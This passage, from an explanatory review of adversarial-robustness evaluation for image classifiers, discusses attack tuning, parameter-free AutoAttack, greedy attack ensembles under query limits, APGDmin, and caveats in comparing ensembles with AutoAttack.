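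### Unequal tuning in comparisons

Tuning lowered the accuracy of all nine CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, but their order is the same under default FMN, APGD and the top configuration. An evaluator who only wants to know which of these models is the most robust at that budget could have used the default settings.

Tuning the attack for only one of two models can reverse their robustness ranking. With the top configuration, M4 has a robust accuracy of 66.1% and M5 has 65.2%. If an evaluator tuned the attack for M4 but used default FMN on M5, M5's figure would be 67.9%, and M5 would appear more robust.

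This can easily happen when researchers propose a new defence. They have little incentive to search for the settings that make their own model look worst, while the older models in the comparison may have faced years of stronger attacks. Using the same settings for every model only partly solves the problem, since those settings may suit one model better than another. It is fairer to give every model the same search procedure, number of trials and number of tuning images.

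Researchers who propose a new attack have the opposite incentive, to tune their own method and leave its rivals at their defaults. Mura and colleagues tuned FMN with 32 trials per configuration, while they ran APGD with no tuning and no random restarts. They removed the random starts so that all attacks began from the original image, but the attacks still differed greatly in total computation.

### Attacks without free parameters

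AutoAttack, by contrast, gives evaluators no hyperparameters to tune. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) calls it a "parameter-free ensemble" and uses it as the standard test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity partly to its fixed hyperparameters and reports running it at several l-infinity budgets on 1,024 images per model.

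"Parameter-free" means only that the user has nothing to tune. APGD still uses values its developers chose, such as those that determine when it halves the step size. These values work well on many models but can fail on an unusual defence, as with k-winners-take-all. Fixed rules make results easier to reproduce and harder to manipulate, while tuning can give a tighter upper bound. On the CIFAR-10 models, the top configuration of HO-FMN was within 1.4 points of APGD in either direction, so tuning mostly brought FMN level with an attack that needs no tuning. FMN's remaining advantage was producing the whole curve in one run.

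Scionis and colleagues have since combined these two advantages in APGDmin, an attack that keeps APGD's automatic step-size rule but adjusts its own budget as FMN does. Scionis also shared first authorship of *HO-FMN* with two others, yet the 2026 study uses the default hyperparameters for all existing attacks. It relies on random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong classes instead of a new hyperparameter search for each model.

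In 2021, Yao and colleagues published Adaptive AutoAttack, which searches through combinations of attack components for each defence. Mura and colleagues write that it does not optimise the attacks' hyperparameters, while Scionis and colleagues write that it tunes them automatically. Both groups agree that it works at a single budget, so each search gives only one point on the curve.

Language models can now take over some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether they can break published defences without human help. It found that they did best when they wrote code for a standard attack such as PGD, ran it against the defence and then improved it repeatedly. A language model can change the attack in ways that HO-FMN's search cannot, such as by adding a way around a processing step that blocks the gradient. The benchmark requires 1,000 perturbed images within a given bound, so even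 a successful attack produces a single point on the security curve unless the language model also records the smallest perturbation for each image.

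## Combining several minimum-norm attacks under a query limit

An evaluator tunes a single attack to find smaller distances. The evaluator can also run several attacks on every input and keep the smallest distance found for each. Each extra attack uses more queries, so the evaluator has to decide which attacks to run and for how long.

### The smallest distance for each input

Suppose three attacks find the following l-infinity distances for three inputs, in units of 1/255.

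| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Input 2 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Input 3 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean distance | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| Accuracy at 6/255 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Each attack does best on a different input. At a budget of 6/255, each attack alone leaves two inputs correctly classified, while the three together leave only one.

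As with the attack frontier, adding an attack can never raise the curve at any budget, because it can only reduce each input's smallest distance or leave it unchanged.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this method attack bundling and gives an example in which 100 attacks each fool a model on a different one of 100 inputs. The model's accuracy is 99% under any single attack but 0% under the bundle. Random restarts of one attack also count as a bundle.

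Such extreme cases are rare. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also recommends taking the worst case for each input, but notes that the best single attack often comes close to the combined result. In the AttackBench tests, no attack matched the frontier on every model, which Cinà and colleagues took as a reason to try combinations.

### Choosing attacks by gain per query

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) automated the choice of attacks for a single perturbation budget. Its method, AutoAE, starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that fool the model on the most additional images per attack step.

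The resulting ensemble provably reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same number of steps. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an attack adds less when earlier attacks have already succeeded on some of the same images. The guarantee covers only the model and images used to build the ensemble.

AutoAE nevertheless worked well on other models. Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for l-infinity and one for l2, each using a single CIFAR-10 model, and tested them on 45 RobustBench defences. The ensembles set a new lowest known accuracy on 29 of them. The improvements could be tiny. On one leading model, accuracy was 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.53% under AutoAE.

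In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis and colleagues apply a similar greedy rule to whole curves. They measure progress by attack optimality, which scores how close a curve comes to the attack frontier, averaged over 17 training models. At each step, the method picks the allowed increase in an attack's queries that raises this average most per added query.

For example, suppose the current ensemble scores 97.0% and there are three options:

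- Extending one attack from 400 to 500 queries would raise the score to 97.2%, a gain of 0.2 points per 100 queries.
- A restart of 300 queries would raise it to 97.9%, a gain of 0.3 points per 100 queries.
- A new attack with 1,000 queries would raise it to 98.5%, a gain of 0.15 points per 100 queries.

The method chooses the restart, although the new attack has the largest total gain.

Diminishing returns apply here too, since the smaller an input's distance already is, the less an attack can shorten it. But Scionis and colleagues do not prove a bound like AutoAE's. They also restrict the order in which their method can add some runs, and Liu and colleagues' proof does not cover that restriction.

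### Restarts, targeted runs and APGDmin

The pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, though not all of them work in every norm. Each attack has an ordinary run, which accepts any wrong class and has no random start. Most also have five restarts from random points. A restart can receive queries only if the same attack's ordinary run has some.

Each attack also has nine targeted runs, one for each of the nine most likely wrong classes according to the model. On CIFAR-10, these are all the wrong classes. If a run finds a misclassification into a class other than its target, that also counts. The run for a given class cannot receive more queries than the run for the next more likely class.

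Every run lasts up to 500 steps, or 1,000 queries. If APGDmin uses all three kinds of run with each of its two loss functions, the l-infinity pool contains 60 runs, which would take up to 60,000 queries per image.

APGDmin is the new attack in the pool, a minimum-norm version of APGD for l1, l2 and l-infinity. Repeated APGD runs had done well in AttackBench, but each of the ten runs had only about 200 queries. APGDmin puts all its queries into one run:

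1. It sets its first budget from the same kind of estimate of the distance to the decision boundary as FMN.
2. It takes projected gradient steps within that budget, as APGD does.
3. After each step, it shrinks or expands the budget much as FMN does, by smaller amounts as the run goes on.
4. It scales the step size with the budget. If the budget falls from 8/255 to 4/255, a step of 2/255 becomes 1/255.
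5. At checkpoints, it can halve the step size and return to the best adversarial example.

The fourth rule matters because APGD sets its step size for a fixed budget. Without rescaling, the steps would become too large as the budget shrank.

### Nested tiers of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries

The greedy method only adds queries, so Scionis and colleagues save the ensemble when it reaches 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble includes all the queries of the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and resume the same runs later. The table shows how the largest ensemble divides its 12,000 queries.

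| Norm | Ordinary runs | Restarts | Targeted runs | Attack with the most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 | σ-zero, 8,500 |
| l1 | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 | APGDmin, 9,000 |
| l2 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 | PDGD, 6,100 |
| l-infinity | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 | APGDmin, 7,500 |

PDGD is a primal-dual attack related to PDPGD. Under l1 and l-infinity, the method spends most of its queries repeating a few attacks from new starting points. DDN led AttackBench's l2 rankings, but the method gives it no queries in any tier, probably because DDN finds much the same perturbations as the chosen attacks.

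FMN receives 1,000 queries under l-infinity, but only 300 each under l0 and l1 and none under l2. Its ordinary l1 run stops after 100 queries, having completed 50 of its 500 planned steps. The step size is still near its starting value at that point, so a run planned for 50 steps might have done better with the same number of queries.

Raising the query limit from 4,000 to 12,000 improves the average score modestly. On the 13 defences held out from the construction, the score rises from 97.83% to 98.94% under l1, from 98.83% to 99.56% under l2, and from 99.29% to 99.57% under l-infinity.

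These scores differ from the training models' scores by less than 0.4 points, so the chosen attacks worked about as well on the held-out defences. However, 11 of these 13 defences come from a paper or research group that also supplied a training model. Most of the test therefore covers familiar kinds of defence, and the result is weaker evidence of how well the attacks would work on a new kind.

### Results against AutoAttack

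Scionis and colleagues compared the ensembles with AutoAttack by attack optimality over the whole curve and by robust accuracy at the usual reference budget. The reference budgets are 12 in l1, 0.5 in l2 and 8/255 in l-infinity for CIFAR-10, and 40, 3.0 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table gives the results for the 13 held-out defences at 12,000 queries.

| | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
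| AutoAttack's average score | 97.83% | 97.14% | 99.23% |
| Ensemble's average score | 98.94% | 99.56% | 99.57% |
| Ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack on the whole curve | 13 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack at the reference budget | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Average lead at the reference budget | Ensemble, 0.6 points | Ensemble, 1.5 points | AutoAttack, 0.2 points |

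The evidence for the ensembles is strongest under l2. Most of their average lead over AutoAttack there comes from three ImageNet models, whose accuracy is 3.9 to 4.8 points lower under the ensemble than under AutoAttack. On the other ten models, the average difference is 0.7 points.

Under l-infinity, four of the five results counted in the ensemble's favour at the reference budget are ties. AutoAttack's largest lead is on I6, an ImageNet model, where it reduces accuracy to 32.2% and the ensemble reduces it to 33.1%. AutoAttack also uses far fewer queries there, an average of 3,244 per image, because it stops on each image once it succeeds. It is therefore the better choice for a single l-infinity budget.

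An evaluator who wants a whole curve has more reason to use the ensemble. AutoAttack uses roughly 96 more queries per image, on average, for each percentage point of accuracy that remains. Ten AutoAttack runs spread evenly along the curve would take about 50,000 queries per image, four times as many as the largest ensemble.

### Interpolation and the choice of frontier

The whole-curve comparison puts AutoAttack at a disadvantage. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines, whereas each ensemble's curve uses all 1,000 distances. Where AutoAttack's true curve is convex, falling more and more gradually, these lines lie above it, and the extra area lowers AutoAttack's score.

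An idealised curve shows roughly how large this error is. Suppose true accuracy falls exponentially as the budget grows, and an evaluator runs a perfect attack at the nine budgets where accuracy is 90%, 80% and so on down to 10%. With 1,000 images, joining these measurements with straight lines lowers the attack's score by only about 0.1 points. But a straight line from the last measurement to the budget where the frontier reaches zero would lower it by another 2.5 points, because the curve's long tail is far from straight.

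Scionis and colleagues do not explain how they extended AutoAttack's curve beyond its largest tested budget. The loss cannot have been 2.5 points on every model, since AutoAttack scored at least 99% on ten of the 13 under l-infinity. But even a much smaller error could change the number of wins under that norm, because the ensemble won three of its ten by less than 0.2 points. Drawing the ensemble's curve from the same ten budgets would have made the comparison fairer. The l2 result does not depend on interpolation, since the ensemble also did at least as well on every held-out model at the reference budget.

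A separate concern is that the frontier comes from the same pool as the ensembles and excludes AutoAttack's results. This has little effect on which method wins, because both scores for a model use the same clean accuracy, end point and frontier area. The method with the smaller area under its curve therefore gets the higher score.

Even a score near 100% does not rule out missed perturbations, since it measures only how well an ensemble matches its own pool. On I6, AutoAttack succeeded within 4/255 on at least nine images where the ensemble failed. Adding AutoAttack's successful perturbations to the pool would lower the measured curve. Small shortfalls in the score also matter, since a one-point shortfall on the idealised exponential curve means that the mean distance is 6.5% too large.

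### Combining attacks and tuning them

Scionis and colleagues kept the default hyperparameters, except for one change to PDPGD under l0, and did not include HO-FMN, so their experiments do not show whether combining attacks works better than tuning one.

An evaluator could also tune one attack and then run it alongside others. Tuning one FMN configuration as Mura and colleagues did takes about 1.6 million queries, which would leave most of the 12 million that the largest ensemble uses on 1,000 images. A fair test would compare default ensembles, a tuned attack and a mixture of the two at the same total number of queries, including those used for tuning.

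### Rejecting a weaker model early

A developer can use the nested tiers to reject a new model early, as Scionis and colleagues did when they compared C9 with C6. The developer tests the new model with the 4,000-query ensemble and compares the resulting curve with an established model's curve from the full 12,000 queries, on the same images and in the same norm.

If the new model's curve is lower at every budget, more queries cannot raise it, so the developer can stop and save 8,000 queries per image. If the curves cross or nearly touch, the developer resumes the runs.

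The condition includes a budget of zero, where extra queries don't change the accuracy. A new model with higher clean accuracy therefore never meets it, even if its curve is much lower everywhere else. Scionis and colleagues also suggest comparing the areas under the curves, which would let the developer reject such a model.

The rule reliably predicts the result of the full test. To conclude that the new model is actually less robust, the developer must also assume that the established model's measured curve is close to its true one. This seems reasonable in Scionis and colleagues' example. At 8/255, the new model, C9, has 36.0% accuracy after 4,000 queries, while the established model, C6, has 66.7% after 12,000. For C6's true accuracy to be as low as 36.0%, the attacks would have had to miss working perturbations for about 307 of its 1,000 images, and AutoAttack found almost the same accuracy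 for C6, 66.5%.

The assumption is much riskier if the established model obstructs gradients. Suppose its true accuracy at 8/255 is 10%, but the attacks fail so often that they measure 70%. A new model with a true accuracy of 60% could then have the lower measured curve at every budget, and the developer would reject it and keep the established model, which is far weaker. Before relying on the rule, the developer should test the established model with black-box attacks or attacks adapted to its design.

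### White-box attacks and a fixed pool

The ensembles cannot provide that check because their pool contains only gradient-based white-box attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that this pool does not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients or contain non-differentiable steps. AutoAttack does include one black-box method, Square Attack. Adding such methods to the pool would be simple in principle, since the ensemble needs only a distance for each input, but the query count would have to cover both kinds of attack.

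They also note that all their scores, including the Defense Optimality Index for models, are relative to a pool, so they have released a fixed reference pool to make later results comparable.

Building an ensemble also takes many queries that are not included in the three tiers, because the greedy method needs the results of every attack on every training model. Evaluators who use the published ensembles avoid this work, and adding a new attack requires running only that attack.

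No independent replication appears to have been published by early October 2026, about three months after the paper. Some of its authors also helped develop FMN, σ-zero and AttackBench, so a test by another group, on other defences and with AutoAttack in the pool, would be especially useful.
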